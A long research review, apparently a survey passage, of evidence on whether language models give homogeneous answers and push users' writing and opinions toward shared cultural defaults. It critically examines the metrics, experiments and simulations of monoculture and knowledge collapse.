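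Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'. It was also one of the three languages the models translated into worst. The better a model translated into a language, the more it tended to repeat itself in that language, compared with people. Davey and colleagues can't say whether better command of a language causes the loss of variety, but the association suggests that better language coverage alone won't make answers more diverse.

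Ten of the study's 13 languages are European, and none is Arabic or a South Asian language. The study also left out commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It therefore fills the largest gap in the hivemind evidence for only some of the relevant people and models.

### The same meaning in different words

Two answers can have similar embeddings even when readers notice differences between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers with an embedding similarity of 0.852. Human raters gave the pair only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity because the answers defined their subject differently and had different layouts.

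The researchers had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers and checked 25 measures against the ratings. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding software gave a correlation of 0.61. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to people's ratings of similarity in form, such as length and use of lists.

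They then applied all 25 measures to English answers from 18 models and expressed the results on a common scale:

N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within a model).

A score of 1 means that switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. A score of 0 means that two models' answers to one request are as different as two answers picked at random from all the requests. For embeddings and for BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, the sums are

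embeddings: (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91

shared wording: (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) ≈ 0.34.

The sentence-by-sentence method scored 0.81, so the models' answers seem to have similar content. They differ most in wording, especially in their openings and closings.

The score of 0.91 needs some care because it relies on a comparison with random answers to mostly unrelated requests, the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Any two answers on the same topic will look close next to those. The raw distances make the models look less alike. Answers from two different models were 0.176 apart and two answers from the same model were 0.101 apart, so switching models increased the distance by about 74%. Qiu and colleagues themselves advise using N only to rank the measures.

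### Are models growing more alike?

To look for a trend, Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models, one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Ai2's OLMo, Z.ai's GLM and IBM's Granite. The table shows how much the distance between models changed over the period. A minus sign means models grew more alike.

| What the measure compares | Change in distance between models |
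|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Judged by embeddings alone, models appear to be converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) reported that embedding distances between models fell from 2023 to 2026. The two studies' embedding results therefore agree, and the disagreement is over whether embeddings are enough to show convergence.

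The most relevant evidence against convergence in the table is the 9.6% rise in sentence-level distance, which comes from the method that best matched people's judgements of meaning. The rise is modest, though, and covers only five families of mostly small models, whose size and design changed from year to year. The change in how models end their responses is less relevant because it isn't evidence about their views.

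The trend is clearer within each model. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. A user who asks a newer model the same question twice will usually get less varied answers than an older model would have given.

### Training that rewards one good answer

Qiu and colleagues also compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of post-training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The models also grew more alike on the sentence-level and wording measures. Both models come from Ai2, so their training material may have been more similar than that of two competitors' models.

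Ratings collected by Jiang and colleagues suggest how preference training could make answers less varied. They had 25 people rate each of 15 answers to 50 requests, and found that people often disagreed about which answer was better or considered several equally good. In these cases, reward models, the automated raters that developers use, tracked the human ratings less well. A reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher trains the assistant to give that answer more often. If several developers' reward models score the same answer higher, their assistants could end up giving the same answer, though the study didn't test whether this happens.

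### Counting claims

Two essays on the Berlin Wall can have the same general meaning but mention different facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the facts to measure the risk of knowledge collapse, the narrowing of the ideas in circulation as people come to rely on models.

The researchers tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop, and historical events and figures from 12 countries. They wrote 200 different prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered each prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with retrieval, which gave it passages from a web search, for a total of about 1.7 million answers.

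A language model then split the answers into 70 million separate claims. Other software put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. This keeps contradictory claims apart, whereas embeddings can rate them as very similar. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have an embedding similarity of 0.94.

### Working out Hill-Shannon diversity

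Simply counting the groups would treat a claim that appears once in a million answers like one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. It is the exponential of entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, each share is 0.25 and

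D = exp(−4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25) = exp(1.386) = 4.

If one claim has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each,

D = exp(−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = exp(0.250 + 0.691) ≈ 2.6.

The second model makes four different claims, but its answers are only as diverse as if it made 2.6 claims equally often. A score twice as high means twice the effective number of claims, so the score is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity of 0.8.

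The score also depends on how much of a model's repertoire the sample has captured. Suppose researchers take 100 claims from each of two models. In model A's sample, 5 claims appear only once and 10 appear twice. In model B's, 40 appear once and 10 appear twice. Claims that appear only once are a sign that many others remain unseen. The standard formula estimates coverage, the chance that the model's next claim will be one already in the sample, from the number of claims that appear once (f₁) and twice (f₂) in a sample of n:

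coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

This gives a coverage of about 95% for model A and 60% for model B. A's sample contains nearly everything A is likely to say, but B's misses much of what B would say, so comparing the scores directly would understate B's advantage. Wright and colleagues therefore cut the samples down at random until each matched the coverage of the least complete one.

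### What the claims showed

Diversity rose over time in every model family tested except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score, 2,621, and its claims were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's.

The top 40 Google results for each topic still did better, scoring 3,110, about 19% more than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers couldn't fully correct for this. But 40 pages usually have many authors, and few people read that far, so the result reflects what a population could find by searching rather than what one person would learn from the first page or two.

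Larger models made less diverse claims. Without retrieval, small models scored about 1,129 for diversity, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 724. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known facts. Another possibility is that small models score higher because they make more mistakes. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that named a different founder of information theory in every answer would get a high score.

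Retrieval raised the average score by about 656 points, or 70%. The gains were larger for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Retrieval helped more where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics). The searches came from the United States, which may have favoured some countries' sources. Retrieval can therefore pass on a bias in the search engine, and its benefits could shrink if models come to write much of what it finds.

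Wright and colleagues matched claims that models made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries, to find out whose accounts the models reproduced. For five countries, the models reproduced a significantly more diverse set of claims from the English articles than from the local ones. The local articles had no significant advantage for any country. All the prompts were in English, so the models might have drawn more on local accounts if asked in the local language. A longer English article also contains more claims to match, which could explain some of the difference.

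### Why the trends disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the measure alone. When Wright and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers using the cosine method from *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the effects of model size and retrieval, though search still came out ahead.

Findings on repetition also conflict. Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more, while Wright and colleagues found that they make a wider range of claims. Qiu's team gave a model exactly the same request at least 30 times, while Wright's team made 200 different requests about each topic. Both findings could be right, because a newer model might write almost the same essay on democracy every time but mention other facts when asked for a speech or a school lesson. The wider range of claims could also simply come from newer models including more detail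 in each answer.

Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, so a rise in the scores doesn't show that models are becoming more different from one another. Suppose two models each make 1,000 equally common claims about the Berlin Wall. Each model scores 1,000 regardless of what the other says, but someone who consults both will find 1,000 different claims in total if the models make the same ones and 2,000 if none overlap.

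### Metaphors, facts and values

When every model compares time to a river, readers lose some variety, but the comparison misleads nobody. The repetition matters more to a teacher who receives 30 essays built on the same image than to someone who needs one metaphor for a speech.

Some convergence on facts is desirable. Every model should give the same date for the fall of the Berlin Wall. Convergence is harmful when models all select the same facts, for example by describing a country's history only through the events that English-language sources emphasize. Counting the different claims that models make can detect this narrowing, as long as someone also checks that the claims are true.

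Models can also agree on values while differing in style and facts. If a user asks about taking a job far from ageing parents, one model might cite statistics and another might tell a story, but both might treat the user's career as the starting point. Models' shared lean toward American answers on moral surveys is evidence of this kind of convergence, which the studies of metaphors and claims don't measure.

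Models that give similar everyday answers can still disagree about politics. DeepSeek-V3's answers to open-ended requests resembled GPT-4o's, but its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, strongly favoured China's government in the audits by Waight and colleagues. An embedding could easily miss such a difference, since two paragraphs about Taiwan can use nearly the same words and disagree about whether it is a country.

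## Do biased models change how people write and think?

Biased suggestions change what people write, and in short experiments they also change the opinions people report immediately afterwards. Nobody has shown that these changes in opinion last, and the experiments on opinion have mostly used political topics rather than cultural ones.

Much of this research uses autocomplete, where a model's suggestions appear in grey as a person types. Users usually can't give the model a persona prompt or name a country, so the suggestions start from the model's cultural default.

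### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had only ever lived in one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers gave 65 randomly chosen participants suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

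GPT-4o's prompt included the topic but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, its first suggestion was a Westerner in all but one case and never matched the person they finally chose.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings, then trained a classifier to predict from the embeddings whether an Indian or an American had written each text.

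| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most interesting case because they mention few dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's nationality. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails in the group with suggestions, so a classifier that always guessed "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The actual classifier was right 60% of the time, which is only slightly better. But requests for leave are formulaic, and the model's most common suggestions for them included "finds you well". The writers may have lost their own way of opening an email rather than their attitude to a boss.

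Suggestions also made Indians' texts more like other Indians' texts, and Americans' more like other Americans'. Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 must therefore come from everyone using the same model. To measure how far each group moved toward the other, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who didn't. Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations toward unaided American writing, and Americans' moved 0.12 toward unaided Indian writing. Both shifts are small. Indians also took more of their final text from the model (53%, against 42% for Americans), which could partly explain why their writing moved further.

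The statistical tests make the similarity results look more certain than they are, because they treat every pair of texts as a separate observation. The study had 118 people but 6,960 cross-country pairs, and each text appears in dozens of them.

### The detail that disappeared

In the examples Agarwal and colleagues give, texts written with AI suggestions contain less cultural detail than texts written without them. One Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps, while a text written with suggestions called the festival a time of "happiness and warmth". Another unaided writer explained that Malabar biryani is made with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted writer praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues do not report a count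 of such details, and different people wrote the texts being compared, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject is weaker. Sushi was the favourite food of none of the 24 Indians who wrote alone and three of the 36 who had suggestions. If three of the 60 had been going to choose sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the second group with probability

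(36 × 35 × 34) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.21.

The share who chose Christmas barely changed, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but the groups were so small that this is a difference of a few people. The researchers treat these results only as a possibility worth testing.

### Did Americans benefit more?

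Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant helped Americans more than Indians, but their data don't support this well. Suggestions cut the time Indians took to finish a text by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180, and the time Americans took by 31%, from 232 seconds to 161. The two reductions did not differ significantly.

The conclusion is based on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Americans scored slightly higher on it. But writing speed includes the words people typed themselves. Suppose two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four. They score 0.2 and 0.1, even if the suggestions saved neither of them any time. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower regardless of how much time the suggestions saved.

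The researchers also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often than Americans did, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4%. They call this difference large and significant, but they tested it on 100 computer-generated resamples per country as if each were new data. The resamples varied by 4.2 and 4.8 points, which implies an uncertainty of about √(4.2² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.4 points in the 4.1-point gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment does support the findings that Indians saved about as much time as Americans did and that their texts became harder to recognise as Indian.

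### When the user and the model share a culture

If a mismatch between user and model has drawbacks, a match should have benefits. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such benefits in three studies. In the first, they gave multiple-choice questions from established psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. Both companies' models largely showed the norms, values and styles of thinking of the culture their training text came from.

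This seems to contradict Haslett and colleagues, who found that Chinese and American models both answered moral surveys more like Americans. The two studies used different questions, and Tan and colleagues included styles of thinking as well as values. The language of the questions could matter too, since GPT and ERNIE each gave different answers in Chinese and English in the experiments MIT Sloan describes. The comparison is also limited to four models from 2023 or earlier, made by two companies, which are too few to represent two countries.

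The second study was an experiment in which people worked on creative problems with a model. Their solutions were more useful, but no more novel, when their cultural background matched the model's. The benefit appeared only in local tasks, not global ones. The third study found the same pattern in workplaces, using reports from employees and their supervisors.

Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to flow, a state of deep absorption in a task. A model that shares the user's assumptions might help because the user doesn't have to stop to explain local customs or correct suggestions that wouldn't work locally. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers who assign people a model can't also assign how absorbed they feel. Work going well may also make people feel more absorbed.

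Part of the benefit may come from who judges the work. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* reports that Chinese and Western assessors both rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate, but both found the Chinese creators' stories more original. If "usefulness" works like appropriateness, a matched model could score well by producing ideas that local judges recognise. That is a real advantage for a local task, because the customers will be local too. It also suggests that foreign models are at a disadvantage particularly on local problems, which a study using only global tasks would miss.

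### From the text to the opinion

People can accept a suggested sentence to save time without believing it, so a change in what they write doesn't prove a change in what they think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of both. In it, 1,506 people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set to argue one side. The assistant affected both the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

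*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who had the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift.

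The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's views changed. The opinions of those who wrote with the biased assistant shifted toward its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it didn't change.

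Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

Opinions in the first experiment shifted even among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted no suggestions, so copying can't be the whole explanation. To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. A topic was more likely to appear in an essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt in full control, because they could always edit the result. This may be why warnings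 fail, since someone can reject a sentence as biased and still write about its subject.

### Strong bias and ordinary bias

All of these assistants were instructed to take one side. A commercial model's lean is usually weaker and less consistent, so the experiments show that assistants can influence people, but not how much an ordinary cultural default does. Nobody has yet tested whether using an unmodified assistant with a measured lean toward, say, individualism changes people's own answers about family duty.

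With ordinary models, heavy use seems to push essays toward taking no position. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reports that extensive use increased the number of neutral essays by nearly 70%. If 20 essays in 100 would otherwise have been neutral, that means about 34. This fits the neutral stance that models often take on political issues. A neutral essay is still a distortion if its writer had a view, and heavy users more often said that the text was less creative and not in their voice. But the result doesn't show that the writers themselves became neutral.

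A writing assistant's influence can also reduce bias. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a study titled *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, in which 672 people evaluated job candidates with a writing assistant. The researchers changed the words the assistant suggested, rather than telling evaluators to be fair, to see whether this would reduce gender bias.

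No one knows how long any such shift lasts. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more alike?"), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu Xia (2026) writes that the assistant still affected people's views in a survey weeks later. Liu appears to have reversed the order of events. In Dolan's account, the first survey came weeks before the writing task, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

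### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

An assistant can improve each person's work while reducing the variety of a group's work. Doshi and Hauser demonstrated this in a 2024 experiment, which Lee (2026) summarises in the Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* ("Why is everything written with AI so similar?"). In the experiment, 293 people wrote short stories, either alone or with the option of getting one idea or up to five from a model, and 600 others rated the stories. Writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those who worked alone. The less creative writers gained the most, about 10.7% for novelty.

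The model's help improved individual stories, but stories written with it were more like one another, which a reader of a single story would not have noticed. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among unaided stories when writers were offered one idea, and by 8.9% when they were offered five.

Later work supports the finding but suggests that the effect is modest. Lee reports a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. On average, the work became more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. Comparisons with unaided writers may also overstate the difference AI makes outside a laboratory, where people without a model might look at the first page of search results or copy last year's winning proposal, which also makes work more alike.

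Editing has a similar effect on style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When models polished or rewrote texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11–29%.

Sourati and colleagues found that the core content survived such rewriting. Jaques reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays from 2021 even when told to correct only the grammar. Both could be right, since an essay can keep its subject and main points while its emphasis or degree of certainty changes, and a statistically significant change needn't be large. The emphasis is what matters for cultural bias. "We worship Laxmi and exchange gifts" and "We exchange gifts and also worship"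 have much the same content, but the second makes worship secondary.

There are signs of the same process outside experiments. Lee cites a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages. It found that the 20 words that models most overuse had become more common in 26 of the languages, by 15.1% on average. Liu Xia describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their articles grew more similar in content and style. These studies cover far more people than any experiment, but they can't show that models caused the changes. Scientists may also be writing more alike because more of them are studying the same subjects. Some people now avoid words that sound machine-written, which would counteract the trend.

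### Longer use, other languages and second opinions

Most of the experiments last for one sitting. *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, a 2026 study in which people in Japan used an AI to develop ideas for increasing a café's sales, lists its single short session among its limitations. The effect could grow with repeated use, if each session moves a person a little further in the same direction. It could also fade, if people learn to recognise the usual suggestions and stop reading them.

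The Indian participants wrote in English on an international platform for paid research, so they were probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians are. Changing the language removed about a quarter of the skew in Haslett and colleagues' survey, so suggestions in Hindi might be less American. Few experiments in other languages test writing. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), for example, showed people Spanish statements, including gender-biased ones from Google's autocomplete, to test whether being told that the text might come from an AI changed their reactions.

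The main experiments also gave each person one assistant, and usually gave everyone the same one. This probably overstates how much variety would be lost if people used several assistants, though not by much if those assistants give similar answers. The effect of using several on people's opinions is harder to predict. Someone who gets opposite arguments about the death penalty from two assistants might end up with the opinion they started with, while someone who gets the same assumption about family duty from both might take it for common sense.

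## Is a loss of diversity across models a harm of its own?

A loss of diversity across models can be a harm of its own, because a view can disappear from all of them without any one model becoming more biased. The loss matters most when people rely heavily on models and each model gives only one view. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical models, hiring simulations and small experiments, and little of it concerns cultural views.

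### Two views and three markets

Suppose half of a population thinks grown children should put their careers first (view X) and half thinks they should put duty to ageing parents first (view Y). Ten equally popular models answer everyone's questions about this choice. In a divided market, five models give only X and five give only Y. In a uniform market, all ten give only X. In a balanced market, every model gives both views equally.

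Hill-Shannon diversity can count equally common views as well as claims, and it splits into two parts:

total diversity = within-model diversity × between-model diversity.

| Market | Bias of each model | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: half give only X, half only Y | 50 points | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform: all give only X | 50 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced: all give both | 0 points | 2 | 1 | 2 |

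Bias here is the gap between the share of a model's answers that favour X and the 50% of people who do.

If a divided market becomes uniform, five models switch from Y to X. Each is 50 points away from the population both before and after the switch. An audit that scored the models one at a time would therefore find no change, although no model now gives the view that half the population holds.

This can still fairly be called bias, but it is bias of the whole market, whose average answer has moved from 50% X to 100% X. Nobody can find it by testing one model, and no single developer can be said to have caused it.

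In a market of ten identical models, users lose no views if each model presents the full range. Similarity between models is therefore a problem only when each model's own range is narrow.

The total also hides what each person gets. Someone who uses a single model hears one view in the divided market and both in the balanced one, though the total is 2 in each. Popularity matters too. If the models that give only X have 90% of the users, the divided market's total falls to

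exp(−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 1.4,

even though half the models still give Y.

### Nowhere else to turn

When one model refuses to write a protest flyer, the user can try another. That stops working if every model refuses the same request.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied this problem in decisions such as hiring. They call it outcome homogenization, which means that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. Their measure is

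homogenization = share of people whom everyone rejects / share expected if the decisions were unrelated.

Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.5³ = 12.5% of applicants get three rejections. If all three use the same software, each still rejects half, but they reject the same people, so 50% of applicants get three rejections. The measure is the ratio of these two rates, 50 / 12.5 = 4.

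Human prejudice is often less uniform than this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could often find less bias by applying elsewhere.

The researchers then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three datasets. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed results, depending on how developers adapted it. Adding a simple classifier on top produced more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. Two apps built on one model may therefore differ more than their shared origin suggests, if their makers have changed it enough.

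Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which newer models rated real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Part of that gap is reasonable, because all the employers were filling the same job and an unqualified applicant should do badly with all of them. A comparison with 20 human recruiters would measure the harm better than a comparison with chance.

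### Wrong in the same way

Similarity between models can do damage on factual questions because models often agree on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

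Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people probably fall for the same ones. The trend with accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that building better models won't solve the problem by itself.

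Shared mistakes limit what users gain from asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't have known which one.

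*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging n forecasts whose errors have correlation r is worth about as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For the three models, that gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasts.

Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. But the human range comes from earlier research, and some events surprise everyone, so the true difference between humans and models on the same questions might be smaller.

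### A better algorithm with worse results

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that a shared algorithm will fail everyone at once in a crisis, as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in normal times, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

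An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one employee. The applicants include two strong candidates, worth 10 each to either firm, and many weak ones, worth 0. Each firm's own recruiter ranks a strong candidate first 60% of the time. A shared algorithm always ranks a strong candidate first, but it gives both firms the same list. On every list, a strong candidate ranked first is equally likely to be either of the two, and the second name is weak. The firms hire in random order, and if a firm's first choice is gone, it hires its second. The table shows a firm's expected gain.

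| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.5 | 5.0 |

Each firm gains by switching from its recruiter to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 5.0 instead of 5.1, because the firm that hires second always finds its first choice already taken. The combined value is highest, at 13, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter.

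The loss is small here, and it would disappear if the algorithm were good enough to rank both strong candidates at the top. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that applicants can benefit from monoculture on average, because those who get several offers have more choice.

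Independent judgement is valuable in hiring models, which assume that some candidates really are better than others. It is also valuable for questions with no agreed answer, such as what a child owes a parent. If one adviser forgets to mention the parents, a second can correct the omission, but only if the second doesn't start from the same assumption.

### How public knowledge could narrow

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as affecting both which ideas are available and which ones people think are available and useful. Even an idea perfectly preserved in an archive is lost in practice if nobody thinks it is worth looking up.

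Peterson simulated 25 people who repeatedly choose whether to draw on the full range of knowledge, use a cheaper AI, or learn nothing. The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. The AI supplies only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent things people learned, and Peterson measured how far it was from the full curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

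With no discount for using AI, the distance from the truth after nine generations was 0.09. With a 20% discount it was 0.22, which Peterson describes as 2.3 times further, and with a 50% discount it was 0.40.

These results depend heavily on the settings. They assume that each new generation treats what the last one knew as the limit of what there is to know. Without that assumption, rare ideas still become scarcer, but the loss doesn't keep growing. If the AI omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the mean, the effect is minimal. People can also prevent much of the damage by noticing quickly that rare knowledge has become valuable. Peterson presents the curve as a metaphor, so the 2.3 figure isn't an estimate for any real technology.

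The simulation has only one kind of AI. Several narrow models could together preserve most of the range of ideas, but only if they left out different ones. This is the strongest link between knowledge collapse and diversity across models.

Collapse can also happen in ways that have less to do with diversity. In the theory presented in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. If AI advice replaces that effort, the contribution stops, and this could happen even with a varied set of language models. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which assesses a theoretical model of this kind, accepts that the risk is real but argues that collapse is not guaranteed. The predicted collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which was not measured in the original work,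 and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

### One global system or several local ones

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare a single AI for everyone with specialised local systems. In their mathematical model, each person starts with a private estimate of some fact. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with their contacts' beliefs and the AI's answer, while the AI updates on what people currently believe.

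If the AI updates too quickly, it feeds people's own beliefs back to them as if they were new evidence. Above a certain updating speed, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves learning across the range of societies studied.

They also prove that replacing the local systems with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. For example, if people on the coast know about fish and people inland know about cattle, local systems can learn each subject from those who understand it. The global system has to give each group the same weight on both subjects, so giving the coast more weight improves its answers about fish and worsens its answers about cattle.

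The result depends heavily on that restriction, but a real language model can learn about fish from one set of texts and about cattle from another. The researchers also leave the case of several competing global systems to future research, although that case is closer to today's market than a single system is.

### Ten rounds of retraining

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports the most direct experiment on this question. Hodel and West used two small, old models, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and randomly divided a fixed amount of English text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of passages from that share. They pooled and shuffled all the continuations, then divided them equally among the copies as training text for the next round.

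They repeated this for ten rounds and measured the copies' perplexity on human-written text that none had been trained on. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

A single model did best at first, when it had the advantage of learning from all the original text, but then worsened rapidly. Sixteen copies started badly but improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, four copies did best for both OPT and GPT-2. With larger versions of the models, which had about 350 million parameters, the best number rose to sixteen. Adding 10% of original text in every round made the differences smaller but didn't change the general pattern.

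Hodel and West suggest that variety helps because a copy can learn from the others' text what it missed. But dividing the text also means each copy trains on less of it, which helps once its quality has declined. So they also compared pairs of copies, and two copies trained on different parts of the text did better than two trained on the same part. Each copy trained on the same amount of text in this test, though the first pair also had twice as much original text between them.

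The experiment measured model collapse, the decline of models trained on model-written text. Despite the paper's title, it did not measure a narrowing of what people know. It gives some reason to think that models would degrade faster in a market with one dominant model if developers kept training on that model's output.

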